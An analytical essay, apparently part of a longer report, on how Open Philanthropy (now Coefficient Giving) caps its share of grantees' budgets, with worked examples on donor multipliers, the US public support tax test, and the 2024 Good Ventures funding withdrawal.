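Karnofsky still thought it was unhealthy for an organisation to have just one funder. Such an organisation isn't accountable to anyone else, and it lacks freedom. Its staff may worry that annoying Open Philanthropy will lose them their funding, and they won't have built up other donors to turn to. Karnofsky thought this also made the relationship worse for Open Philanthropy. Wiblin went further and suggested that organisations should almost always refuse to become so dependent, because they would end up treating the funder as a line manager who knew less about the work than they did.

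Karnofsky agreed that other donors still had a role. Their gifts gave organisations a broader base of support, and he thought they also led Open Philanthropy to give some extra money, though less than a dollar for each dollar the other donors gave.

The same problem existed across longtermism, which aims to improve the distant future and includes much of the work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had once expected to provide more than half of all the money longtermist work would ever receive. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this had been unhealthy in many ways. He had spent a lot of time looking for ways to give up some of Open Philanthropy's decision-making power without causing other problems, and had found it hard to deal with people in the community at all when so many of them needed its money. He was glad that other large donors had since appeared.

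Karnofsky's account fits what Muehlhauser wrote in 2017, but "only ever nervousness" is a bit too mild. Beckstead had ruled out funding more than 50 percent of 80,000 Hours' budget, and Open Philanthropy had then used an exact formula that cost the charity several hundred thousand dollars. Wiblin worked there, so he had good reason to think there was a rule.

### Paying a fair share

Karnofsky also said that Open Philanthropy sometimes set its contribution differently. It estimated how much longtermist money might be available to support an organisation, worked out what fraction of that money was its own, and paid that fraction of the cost. The fraction was often about two-thirds.

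As an invented example, suppose Open Philanthropy has $120 million available for organisations of a certain kind and other donors have $60 million. Open Philanthropy has 120 / (120 + 60), or two-thirds, of the money. If an organisation needs $3 million, Open Philanthropy's fair share is therefore $2 million.

The other donors might not pay the remaining $1 million. The table compares the fair-share calculation with a strict cap of two-thirds of actual income.

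| Other donors actually give | Open Philanthropy pays its fair share | Its share of the organisation's income | Open Philanthropy would pay under a two-thirds cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | 67 percent | $2 million |
| $400,000 | $2 million | 83 percent | $800,000 |
| $100,000 | $2 million | 95 percent | $200,000 |

A funder can therefore pay what it considers a fair two-thirds and still end up providing 95 percent. Karnofsky didn't say that the 95 percent cases came about this way, and some may have been organisations that nobody else wanted to support. But the calculation is closer to splitting than to a budget-share cap, because it sets the funder's share of the cost regardless of how much other donors actually give.

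Open Philanthropy's fair share depends on which other donors count. Karnofsky's test was whether their money would be eligible to support the organisation. If donors with half of the other $60 million would never fund a group because it's too controversial, only $30 million of that counts, and Open Philanthropy's fair share rises to 120 / 150, or 80 percent. This seems sensible, since it would be strange to give an unpopular group less because some rich people dislike it. The test also gives Open Philanthropy's staff a lot of discretion, because they have to guess what other donors would consider funding.

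A fair share can also fall. If new donors brought another $60 million, Open Philanthropy would have half of the money and would pay $1.5 million of the $3 million. Karnofsky thought in 2021 that its share might fall a lot for this reason.

### What Coefficient Giving has said

The most recent staff comments about shares appeared in December 2024, in that year's suggestions for donors (Open Philanthropy, 2024). In a note on Doneer Effectief and Founders Pledge, which raise money for effective charities, Melanie Basnak said her programme chose not to fund such groups fully because it wanted them to find a wider range of donors. Open Philanthropy was also matching gifts to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, dollar for dollar. Another staff member thought the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technical experts move into government, was among the grantees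 that would gain most from more diverse funding. None of the staff gave a maximum percentage, and they were speaking for themselves or their teams.

No public statement by Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a limit on its share of a grantee's budget, or to withdraw the earlier ones. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Effective Giving* asks applicants to show that they could use more money cost-effectively. About a year earlier, Basnak had wanted more diverse funding for the same kind of work.

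Two ideas in Berger's letter about 2025 are hard to reconcile with a strict limit. He described Coefficient Giving's traditional approach as funding anything that is cost-effective enough, which, taken literally, means funding such a project whatever the grantee's other income. He also wrote that some of its best grants had gone to organisations whose founders it had recruited, or that it had more or less created, and that some of its teams planned to do more of this in 2026. An organisation that starts this way will probably get nearly all of its early money from Coefficient Giving.

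Staff may still worry about dependence, but a grantee today can't assume that Coefficient Giving will cover half of its budget, or that it won't cover more.

### Counting shares when donors pool their money

Any limit is also harder to define now that Coefficient Giving advises several donors, as it did well before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, estimated that other donors who took Cockburn's advice had given more than a quarter as much as Cockburn managed for Open Philanthropy. For Bollard, the figure was about 10 percent. Open Philanthropy was also helping to set up a separate criminal justice fund, which Cockburn would oversee. Open Philanthropy didn't list the other donors' gifts on its website, so anyone who looked up a grant there could easily have underestimated how much of the grantee's income depended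 on Cockburn's opinion.

How Coefficient Giving counts its share of a budget could make a large difference to a grantee. For example, a charity might get $1 million from Good Ventures, which won't fund more than half of its budget, and $1 million from other donors. If those donors gave half of their money through one of Coefficient Giving's funds, which passed it on to the same charity, the charity would still receive $2 million.

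| | Good Ventures | Other donors, through Coefficient Giving | Other donors, directly | Charity's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 million | – | $1 million | $2 million |
| After, if the 50 percent limit applies to Good Ventures | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| After, if it applies to Coefficient Giving | – | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |

If the limit applies only to Good Ventures, the charity keeps all of its income, but 75 percent of that income now depends on Coefficient Giving's staff. If the limit applies to all the money Coefficient Giving directs, the charity loses half of its income because some of its donors started taking Coefficient Giving's advice.

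The better version depends on what the limit is for. Pooling protects a charity if Good Ventures runs short of money, because the other donors in the fund can keep giving. But it doesn't help with the problem Karnofsky described in 2021, of grantees being afraid to annoy their funder. If Coefficient Giving's staff lose confidence in a charity, they can stop recommending it to all the fund's donors at once. The charity may never have met the other donors, so it would struggle to win them back.

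Pooling can also change a fair share. In the earlier example, other donors had $60 million. If half of that moved into Coefficient Giving's funds, Coefficient Giving would direct $150 million of the $180 million, and its fair share would rise from 67 to 83 percent without any new money.

Donors other than Good Ventures provided only about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, so the two ways of counting probably still give similar answers in most cases. But according to Berger, the amount those donors contributed had more than doubled in a year.

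### Did the limit come from the GiveWell debate?

The 50 percent limit could be a continuation of the 2015 split. Karnofsky was closely involved in both, and the number is the same. Muehlhauser also introduced the limit right after explaining the giver's dilemma and the choice between funging, matching and splitting.

Muehlhauser's limit, though, was mainly meant to stop an organisation from depending too heavily on one funder, a risk GiveWell had feared for itself in 2013. Karnofsky's description of nervous grantees in 2021 closely matches that fear. GiveWell recommended splitting for a different reason, to keep other donors giving, and the split still left Good Ventures as the dominant funder of some top charities.

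GiveWell's own standard, however, would have limited Open Philanthropy to 20 percent of a grantee's budget. Nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have explained why half was acceptable for other organizations. The most likely reason is that GiveWell had thousands of donors to ask, while a small research group in a new field might not find even one other large funder. Half is also easy to explain, since it means that Open Philanthropy gives as much as everyone else combined.

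Open Philanthropy also remained concerned about other donors' incentives. Beckstead's phrase "coordination/dependence reasons" combines this concern with the one about grantees' dependence, and Berger's match for Fed Up was mainly meant to attract other funders. In December 2016, Karnofsky was still considering how Good Ventures' giving would affect other donors' behaviour.

GiveWell had rejected matching for its top charities, partly because other donors would then decide which charities got Good Ventures' money. This is less of a problem when a funder matches gifts to a single organisation it has already chosen. But the other donors still decide how much the organisation gets, as happened with 80,000 Hours' second grant, which came to $510,000.

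Since the reasons for the split and the limit differ, an argument against the split may not apply to the limit. Even Hoffman, the split's most thorough critic, thought dependence was a fair concern. He suggested asking each charity for its own limit, which resembles what the Center for Global Development had told Open Philanthropy in 2015.

The fair-share calculation draws more on the argument over the split. Hoffman had wanted Good Ventures to pay in proportion to its share of the money available, and Karnofsky had defended paying half. By 2021 Karnofsky was comparing how much money each side had available, much as Hoffman had suggested, and often arriving at a share of two-thirds.

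## What does a cap do to the value of another donor's dollar?

If a funder strictly limits itself to half of a charity's actual income, and the charity has reached that limit, a small donor who gives $100 allows the funder to give another $100. The cap then works like an unadvertised matching offer. Some people concluded this when they heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't supply more than half of a budget, but it isn't true of most other policies a funder might have.

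### The multiplier

Take the earlier charity that needs $4 million for the year. Let *R* be the amount that other donors give, and let *s* be the largest share of the charity's actual income that the funder will provide. The funder can then give at most *sR* / (1 − *s*). It also won't give more than the charity still needs, so it gives the smaller of the two amounts:

Funder's grant = min($4 million − *R*, *sR* / (1 − *s*))

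When the second amount is smaller, the cap limits the grant. The charity's total is then *R* + *sR* / (1 − *s*), which simplifies to *R* / (1 − *s*). Another outside dollar therefore raises the total by 1 / (1 − *s*) dollars. This multiplier is 2 with a 50 percent cap and 3 with a cap of two-thirds.

The cap stops making a difference once other donors give (1 − *s*) × $4 million, which is $2 million with a 50 percent cap and about $1.33 million with a cap of two-thirds. Beyond that point the funder pays whatever the charity still needs, so another outside dollar only reduces the funder's grant by a dollar. The amount that each outside dollar adds to the charity's budget drops at once from $2 or $3, depending on the cap, to zero.

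If the cap is instead a share of the *planned* budget, a funder that will pay up to half of the planned $4 million can give $2 million however little others give. Each extra dollar from another donor then adds exactly $1 to the charity's total, until the charity has all it needs. A fixed grant has the same effect. The table shows the charity's total under each policy, in millions of dollars.

| Funder's policy | Others give 0.5 | Others give 1 | Others give 1.5 | Others give 2 | What the next dollar adds when others give $1 million |
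|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 percent of actual income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | $2 |
| At most two-thirds of actual income | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | $3 |
| At most 50 percent of the planned budget | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | $1 |
| A fixed grant of $1.5 million | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | $1 |
| Whatever gap remains | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |

The charity does best under the policy that makes outside gifts least valuable. A high multiplier means the funder is withholding money it would otherwise have given, which leaves the charity worse off even though each outside dollar has more effect.

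A looser cap also produces a higher multiplier, but on fewer outside dollars. With a 95 percent cap, each outside dollar would bring in $19 from the funder, adding $20 to the charity's budget. This would last only until others had given $200,000, when the charity would have its full $4 million. With a 50 percent cap, each outside dollar would add only $2, but this would last for the first $2 million in outside donations.

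Donors near the threshold can easily overestimate how much their gifts add. Suppose the funder has a 50 percent cap and others have given $1.95 million. A donor who gives another $100,000 raises the charity's total by only $100,000, because the first $50,000 brings in another $50,000 from the funder and the rest replaces money the funder would have given.

Donors can also count the same money twice. Suppose others give $1 million and a funder with a strict 50 percent cap adds $1 million. The charity would have had $2 million less without the other donors, and $1 million less without the funder. Both statements are true, but adding the two amounts credits donors with $3 million when the charity received $2 million.

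### Why the real multiplier is smaller

Karnofsky's view in the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours was that an outside dollar brought in some extra money from Open Philanthropy, but less than a dollar. On that view, each outside dollar would have added between $1 and $2 in total.

The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy's limit was soft. Suppose a donor thinks the funder will keep to its cap with probability *p*, leaving the charity short, and will otherwise fill the whole gap. The donor's dollar adds 1 / (1 − *s*) dollars to the charity's budget in the first case and nothing in the second, so on average it adds *p* / (1 − *s*). With a 50 percent cap and a 75 percent chance that the funder keeps to it, the dollar adds $1.50 on average, which would fit Karnofsky's description. If the chance is only 25 percent, it adds 50 cents, less than the full dollar it would add at a charity whose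 funder had made a fixed grant.

In general, the dollar adds more than a dollar to the charity's budget only if *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. With a 50 percent cap, the donor therefore has to think the funder is more likely than not to keep to it. Since Open Philanthropy often went above half, that would have been a bold assumption about a charity its staff liked. One participant in a 2021 discussion of small donations did not count matching as a significant benefit because Open Philanthropy often provided 66 percent and sometimes 100. The participant sensibly took the 66 percent share as a sign that the cap wasn't strict. If 66 percent had been a strict cap, it would have meant a higher multiplier than a 50 percent cap.

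The value of another donor's dollar also depends on when it is given. A funder usually decides the size of a grant before it knows what others will give, and may then pay it over two or three years. A dollar given after that decision adds a full dollar to the charity's budget. It can affect the funder's giving only at the next renewal, when the funder may give less if the charity has plenty of money in the bank.

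Another donor's dollar in 2017 could have added $0, $1 or $2 to 80,000 Hours' funding, depending on which limit in Open Philanthropy's formula set its second large grant to the charity. If the fixed ceiling of $1.25 million applied, the dollar would not change the grant, so it would add $1. If the limit based on other donors' gifts applied, the grant would rise by a dollar, for a total of $2. If the limit on the bank balance applied, the grant would fall by a dollar, for a total of nothing. The limit based on other donors' gifts ended up setting the grant, so each dollar given in 2017 brought 80,000 Hours $2. The second dollar came only with the later grant, and donors could not have been sure of it when they gave.

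The money a donor brings in from a funder also comes from somewhere. If Good Ventures gives an extra dollar to one charity, it has a dollar less for its other grants, now or later. Let *V* be the good that a dollar does at the charity, *A* the good it does in the funder's other grants, and *M* the multiplier. The outside dollar is then worth:

*V* + (*M* − 1) × (*V* − *A*)

The table gives the result for a donor who thinks a dollar does 10 units of good at the charity.

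| Donor's opinion of the funder's other grants | Multiplier of $2 | Multiplier of $1 | Multiplier of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 units per dollar | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 units per dollar | 8 | 10 | 12 |

A donor who thinks the funder's other grants are nearly as good shouldn't care much about the multiplier, because doubling the charity's gain raises the value of the gift by only a fifth, from 10 to 12. A donor who thinks the other grants are better than the charity should prefer to displace the funder's money. The multiplier matters most to people who like the charity but distrust the rest of the funder's portfolio, as some donors Karnofsky had talked to in 2015 did.

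Two large funders with the same rule can delay or block each other's grants. Suppose each refuses to provide more than half of a charity's income, and small donors have given $100,000. The first funder can give $100,000. The second can then give $200,000, which allows the first to add another $200,000. If they keep taking turns, they need 20 grants to bring the charity's income up to its $4 million budget. If there are no small donors, neither funder can go first, and the charity gets nothing. But if the two agreed to give $2 million each, the charity would be fully funded and neither would provide more than half.

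A small gift may therefore achieve little when two funders that cap their share of a charity's budget are each waiting for the other to decide. The charity would gain far more by getting the funders to talk to each other.

### Do small donations still matter?

The cap was part of a broader argument in late 2021 about whether small donors could still contribute anything useful. By then, people had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism causes, and some small donors wondered whether large donors were funding all the good opportunities.

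Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021) that small donors still mattered. He used the example of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. If someone gave the center another $1,000, it might have $1,000 more to spend, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. Or Open Philanthropy might give the center $1,000 less in the next round and spend that money on something else. Todd expected a mixture of the two, but thought that either way the donor would do about as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy did with its last grants.

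This argument holds even if the multiplier is no higher than $1. In terms of the formula, Todd assumed that *V* and *A* are about equal, in which case *M* makes no difference. Todd also cited Shulman's point that a small donor can enter a donor lottery, in which many people pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes. If large sums did more good per dollar than small ones, small donors could use a lottery to get the same advantage.

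One critic thought this was too optimistic. By default, the critic would ask why a project was a good idea if Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it, and why anyone should add money if it was. Whether displaced money does any good depends on how Open Philanthropy makes decisions. If it spends a fixed sum each year on the best things it can find, the $1,000 that a donor frees up goes to something else. But if it funds everything above a certain standard, or everything good that its staff have time to investigate, the $1,000 may go unspent. The critic thought staff time was the most plausible limit, because by Todd's own estimate the large donors were giving away only about 1 percent of their capital each year. On the most pessimistic view, a donation to a charity that Open Philanthropy supported only left Moskovitz with that much more money.

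Todd replied that when more money comes in, large donors can eventually lower their standard and fund slightly weaker projects, so the extra money still achieves something. In his illustration, donors have $10 billion for reducing the risk of human extinction. The first $1 billion achieves 1,000 units per dollar, the next $10 billion achieves 100, and the $100 billion after that achieves 10. The donors can afford everything in the first group and most of the second, so another $1 million from small donors would also achieve 100 units per dollar. It would take another $10 billion to bring the average for new money down to 19.

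The reply depends on the large donors eventually spending what they save. Todd thought they would, because they were still building their staff and expected to find better grants. Another commenter doubted that waiting made sense for AI safety. If AI research was growing by more than a quarter each year and safety research wasn't keeping up, a dollar that Open Philanthropy saved for later might achieve much less than a dollar spent now. In that case a small donor would want the gift to reach the charity, and a multiplier of zero would be a loss.

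The two sides also disagreed about whether a charity can always use a little more money. One commenter pointed out that a research group spends most of its money on salaries, so once it has hired everyone it wants and can manage, the next $1,000 may do far less than the previous $1,000. Todd thought a group could nearly always find a use for 1 percent more money, and that it was better to look at the whole movement's spending, where returns fall smoothly.

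The same commenter noted that the critic's two questions leave out why Open Philanthropy stops giving to a charity. It might stop because more money there would do less good than its other grants, or because of a cap, a tax rule or a worry about other donors' incentives. In the second case, the charity still has unfunded work that is better than the last thing Open Philanthropy funded. Someone who tops up the grant can then do more good per dollar than Open Philanthropy does at the margin, even if Open Philanthropy gives the charity nothing more.

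A budget-share cap can make *V* greater than *A*, and this may be a better reason to give to a capped charity than the multiplier. That reason doesn't depend on the funder reacting to the gift, as long as the funder doesn't give less because of it.

A small donor would need to know why a large funder stopped where it did, but it's hard for an outsider to tell. In late 2021 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was trying to raise $5.4 million and thought it could use up to $12.9 million in 2022. Its staff reported that major grantmakers had several times given it only 25 to 50 percent of what it asked for. Those grantmakers may have wanted other donors to contribute, or they may have thought the rest of the work wasn't worth the price.

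Todd listed several things small donors could do better than large ones. They can support people they know and the large funders don't, projects too small to justify a professional investigation, and political campaigns that may not accept more than $5,000 per person. They can also make an organisation less dependent on its main funder. Todd thought this would be useful until each organisation had three or more large foundations funding it, but only if the small donors decided for themselves where to give. Someone who gives to a charity because Open Philanthropy recommends it will probably stop when Open Philanthropy does.

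*The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (2022), by a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, also concluded that small gifts could have a significant impact. The critic's position weakened further in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Roughly half of the money that people had counted as committed belonged to its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. A donor who had stopped giving in 2021 because they thought billionaires would fund everything would have been relying on money that no longer existed.

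### A tax rule that can act as a cap

A US charity may have to limit one funder's share even if the funder has no cap of its own. American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations face extra taxes and restrictions, and the sponsor of a donor-advised fund that makes a grant to one has to monitor how the money is spent or pay a tax on the grant. A charity that relies on donations usually stays a public charity by passing the public support test.

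The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains the main version of the test in *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025). Over a five-year period, at least a third of a charity's total support must come from governments, the general public and other public charities. A gift from any one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2 percent of that total. Spouses count as one person, so Tuna and Moskovitz would share a single 2 percent allowance.

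Suppose the $4 million charity has existed for ten years and needs $20 million for the current five-year period. Many small donors give a total of $4 million, and two private foundations give $1.5 million each. A large funder is willing to pay the remaining $13 million, or 65 percent, directly. Each of the three large donors can add at most 2 percent of the $20 million, or $400,000, to public support.

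| Source | Amount given | Counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| Small donors | $4 million | $4 million |
| Two foundations | $3 million | $0.8 million |
| Large funder | $13 million | $0.4 million |
| Total | $20 million | $5.2 million, or 26 percent |

The charity falls short of one-third. To find the most it can accept, let *T* be its total support. Public support is then $4 million plus 2 percent of *T* for each of the three large donors, and this has to be at least a third of *T*:

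$4 million + 0.06*T* ≥ *T* / 3

The largest total that satisfies this is about $14.6 million. The small donors and foundations provide $7 million of it, so the large funder can give at most $7.6 million, or 52 percent. The effect is very close to that of a 50 percent cap, though the funder never adopted one.

The one-third test also makes the value of another donor's dollar depend on who gives it. Another dollar from new small donors raises the largest permitted total by about $3.66, so the funder can give $2.66 more. Another dollar from one of the two foundations doesn't raise the total, because that foundation has already reached its 2 percent limit, so the funder would have to give a dollar less. Under an ordinary 50 percent cap, a small donor's dollar and a foundation's dollar would have the same effect.

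If the charity had no other large donors, the funder could provide up to about 69 percent and the charity would still pass the one-third test. The limit falls when there are more large donors, and a charity with few small donors may fail the test however little its main funder gives. So if the charity's problem is its tax status, a cap on one funder's share is a poor substitute for many small donors.

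A charity that falls short in the calculation can still qualify if it has at least 10 percent public support and the facts and circumstances show that it's publicly supported. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* illustrates this with a charity that has 15 percent. The evidence can include a continuing effort to raise money from the public, or a board that represents broad public interests. The charity in the earlier example has 26 percent, so it might well qualify and take the full $13 million. But qualifying depends on a judgement about the charity, and its managers may prefer not to risk it.

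The IRS doesn't apply the test during a charity's first five years, but it advises new charities to keep track because money they accept in those years can count against them in the sixth. A charity that meets the one-third test in one year also keeps its status for the next. It can exclude certain "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts from donors with no close connection to it, but a main funder's regular renewals probably wouldn't qualify because they are expected.

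The most important exception to the 2 percent limit is for gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities. The organisations that sponsor donor-advised funds are usually publicly supported, so a grant from such a fund ordinarily counts in full, unless a donor earmarked the money for that charity. *IRS Provides Some Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds*, from the law firm Adler & Colvin, gives a simple example. A charity that gets all of its money directly from one person is a private foundation, but it's a public charity if that person instead asks a donor-advised fund to give it all of its money.

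In the $20 million example, the funder's $13 million would then count in full, and public support would rise from 26 percent to 89 percent, even though the charity would depend on the funder as much as before.

Open Philanthropy mostly used this route. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* both describe grants as typically coming from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Other grants come from sources including the Good Ventures Foundation itself, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The tax test therefore can't explain most of Open Philanthropy's reluctance to exceed half of a budget. When Bollard cited the test in 2016 as a reason not to give more to Compassion in World Farming USA, he may have had a direct grant in mind, or he may have wanted the group to be able to pass without relying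 on the exception.

That caution would have looked wise a year later, when the IRS proposed in *Notice 2017-73* (2017) to treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the donor behind it when calculating public support. The charity in the example would fall back to 26 percent public support, even with no drop in funding. The proposal never became a rule, and the accounting firm EY (2025) reported in October 2025 that the US Treasury had left the subject out of its latest plan for new guidance. It wasn't clear whether work on it would continue.

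## Does dependence on one funder do harm?

The case for a limit rests mostly on the dangers of depending on one funder. A grantee could suddenly lose most of its income. Its staff might shape their work to please the funder. And if nobody else pays for the work, perhaps nobody else will check whether it's any good.

### The withdrawal of 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It explained that it had added causes too quickly and each one took up its leaders' time and energy. Good Ventures made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and didn't mean it as a judgement on the value of the work. It had already notified the grantees that would be affected first.

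Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, apologised to these grantees for the "negative surprise". He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety.

Neither organisation published a list of what it had dropped, so people compiled one from grantees' reports. Good Ventures had stopped supporting work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. In November, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024) asked organisations what they had lost and whether they had replaced it. The table combines the answers with reports from Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and carries out research on the welfare of wild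 animals. All the accounts are first-hand except the one about the New York University programme, which comes from Wild Animal Initiative.

| Organisation | What it lost | Replacement by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year, half of its budget, after June 2026 | The Navigation Fund planned to give about $1 million for the rest of 2026 |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | Funding after August 2025 | The Navigation Fund planned to give about $200,000 a year through 2026 |
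| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80 to 90 percent of its funding, after 2025 | The Navigation Fund planned to cover 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals | The Navigation Fund would sustain its insect work through 2026; the rest had no secure funding |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Support for the insect scientists it was set up to help | Only part of the money |
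| Leaf, which works with teenagers | Access to grants for community-building with minors | None |

The Navigation Fund, a foundation only about a year old, made a non-binding commitment to cover every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer fund. Most of the replacement money therefore came from one new donor, and the commitments all ended in December 2026. Some other help came later, including a grant of $214,678 to Rethink Priorities for its work on neglected animals, listed in EA Funds' *July to December 2025*.

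Wild Animal Initiative expected to make large cuts even with the Navigation Fund's help. Its most likely plan was to reduce its budget from about $4 million to $2.4 million, mainly by giving 50 to 80 percent less to academic researchers. But Wild Animal Initiative (2025) reported a budget of nearly $3.8 million for 2025 and a target of $4.1 million for 2026, with only $267,000 of that target left to raise. The last of Open Philanthropy's money and the Navigation Fund's grant would cover roughly half of the 2026 target, however, so 2027 would be the hardest test. In 2024 its director thought the Navigation Fund would probably renew its support for 2027 but probably not for 2028.

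The charity had time to adjust because Open Philanthropy honoured a three-year grant of $6 million that had two years left. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement thought a funder owes its grantees time to adjust when its past giving has made them dependent. The commenter compared the withdrawal to a mass layoff, for which US employers have to give more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. In this case, several charities had to look for the same few donors who cared about shrimp or wild animals. A cap on each charity's dependence does little about that, because charities that each got half their budget from the same funder could still all lose it at the same time.

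Doing good work didn't protect grantees either. Several people assured Wild Animal Initiative that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, had a similar experience. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes grants of $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for projects it was already dropping. After the 2024 decision, Lightcone lost the rest of its support. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

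### Would a cap have softened the blow?

Wild Animal Initiative already got about half of its budget from one funder, so a 50 percent cap would hardly have changed its position. The Shrimp Welfare Project got far more than half from one funder, but a cap would have helped it only if it had found other donors.

The charity in the earlier example needs $4 million and can raise $1 million from others. Its main funder gives $3 million if there is no cap, but $1 million under a 50 percent cap.

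| | Income while the funder stays | Income after the funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $4 million | $1 million |
| 50 percent cap, no new donors | $2 million | $1 million |
| 50 percent cap, and the charity finds another $1 million | $4 million | $2 million |

If the charity finds no new donors, the cap reduces the fall in income when the large funder leaves only by lowering the charity's income beforehand. The charity will have fewer staff to lay off, but it ends up with the same $1 million either way and loses $2 million a year until then. The case for a cap therefore depends on whether it leads to more fundraising and whether there are new donors to find.

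Dependence may also make a withdrawal more likely. Berger thought more funders would make the funding more stable, partly by reducing the time and energy Good Ventures spent on being "such a disproportionately large funder". In the comments on Open Philanthropy's post, Moskovitz described burdens besides the money, such as stress, attention and the work of defending grants to critics. He found these harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He wasn't yet convinced that helping insects was a better use of effort than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

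It isn't clear that paying a smaller share would have spared Moskovitz much of this. He complained that people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Critics who blame a funder on that basis probably won't care whether it supplied 40 or 90 percent of the group's income.

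In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had changed its mind about some of this. It was now open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. The update didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates.

### Do grantees feel pressure to please the funder?

Open Philanthropy's staff thought that depending on one funder did harm. In a blog post about relations with grantees, Open Philanthropy described how hard it was to get honest criticism from people who feared losing their funding. When a staff member suggested an activity, a grantee would occasionally respond with a major proposal for it, even if the grantee had good reasons to think it was a bad idea. Casual interest from staff could also lead people to spend a lot of time planning projects that Open Philanthropy never intended to fund.

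Open Philanthropy responded mostly by changing how its staff behaved. They asked grantees what they would complain about "by the water cooler", tried to act on criticism so that critics felt rewarded, and ran a survey that grantees could answer anonymously. They sought out people who were habitually blunt or too powerful to care what Open Philanthropy thought. When they made a suggestion, they tried to say that it was only a passing thought and that the grantee should decide. They needed approval from senior staff before expressing "strong interest" in a grant.

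These measures are sensible, but none of them changes who has the money. One may even add to the guesswork. To avoid raising false hopes, staff often didn't say how interested they were in funding a group, and grantees who don't know where they stand may be more careful about what they say. A reader suggested paying a bonus to grantees who changed the funder's mind about something important. Open Philanthropy answered that such prizes could be a lot of work to get right, and that it was often looking for smaller comments about its processes.

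Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave a first-hand account of pressure in the discussion of the withdrawal. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to bring more funders into the field. He said Open Philanthropy declined to fund them and discouraged him from working on them, mostly in casual conversations with its staff. This is close to the blog post's warning, since a dominant funder's remarks can carry more weight than the speaker intends. Habryka didn't think it was crazy for Open Philanthropy to refuse the money, because another donor, Jaan Tallinn, was in a better position to pay. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged the work, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

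Habryka also made a broader accusation, which he labelled as speculation. In a comment that someone else reposted in Tremlett's discussion, he argued that Open Philanthropy would never openly ask grantees to avoid controversy, but would give less and less money to those who didn't take the hint. As an example, he claimed that it wouldn't fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. Zachary Robinson, who headed the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false." Another person pointed to a grant to a Norwegian think tank, but Habryka had meant American politics. He had also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan groups.

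The October 2025 update suggests that Habryka had noticed a real problem, even if he overstated it. Good Ventures had become open to a "wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work, so it had almost certainly been more restrictive before. Moskovitz had also accepted, based on Habryka's description of how people felt, that his decisions were having an unintended "chilling effect". But he had chosen not to explain individual decisions in detail because he expected critics to use the details against him. Grantees therefore had to guess where the boundaries were, and cautious ones will probably stay well inside them.

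A 50 percent cap seems to do little to stop grantees from keeping quiet to protect their funding. An organisation that would lose half of its income has almost as much reason to keep quiet as one that would lose 80 percent, which may be why GiveWell chose a 20 percent cap for itself. Open Philanthropy's post was also about *potential* grantees, who may receive nothing from a funder and still want to stay on good terms with it. A cap on existing grants doesn't change that.

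### Does anyone else judge the work?

A second funder can notice problems that the first one missed. It can also keep good work going when the first funder makes a mistake or loses interest. The Navigation Fund kept such work going at animal charities, but it didn't provide much of a second opinion on each one. It promised to support a whole group of recurring grantees, so it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's earlier choices.

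Using other donors' money as a test of a charity has a general weakness, because those donors may follow the main funder's recommendations. A charity can then get half its income from them without anyone new having examined its work. Under a cap, their dollars count the same as those of a donor who spent a month investigating.

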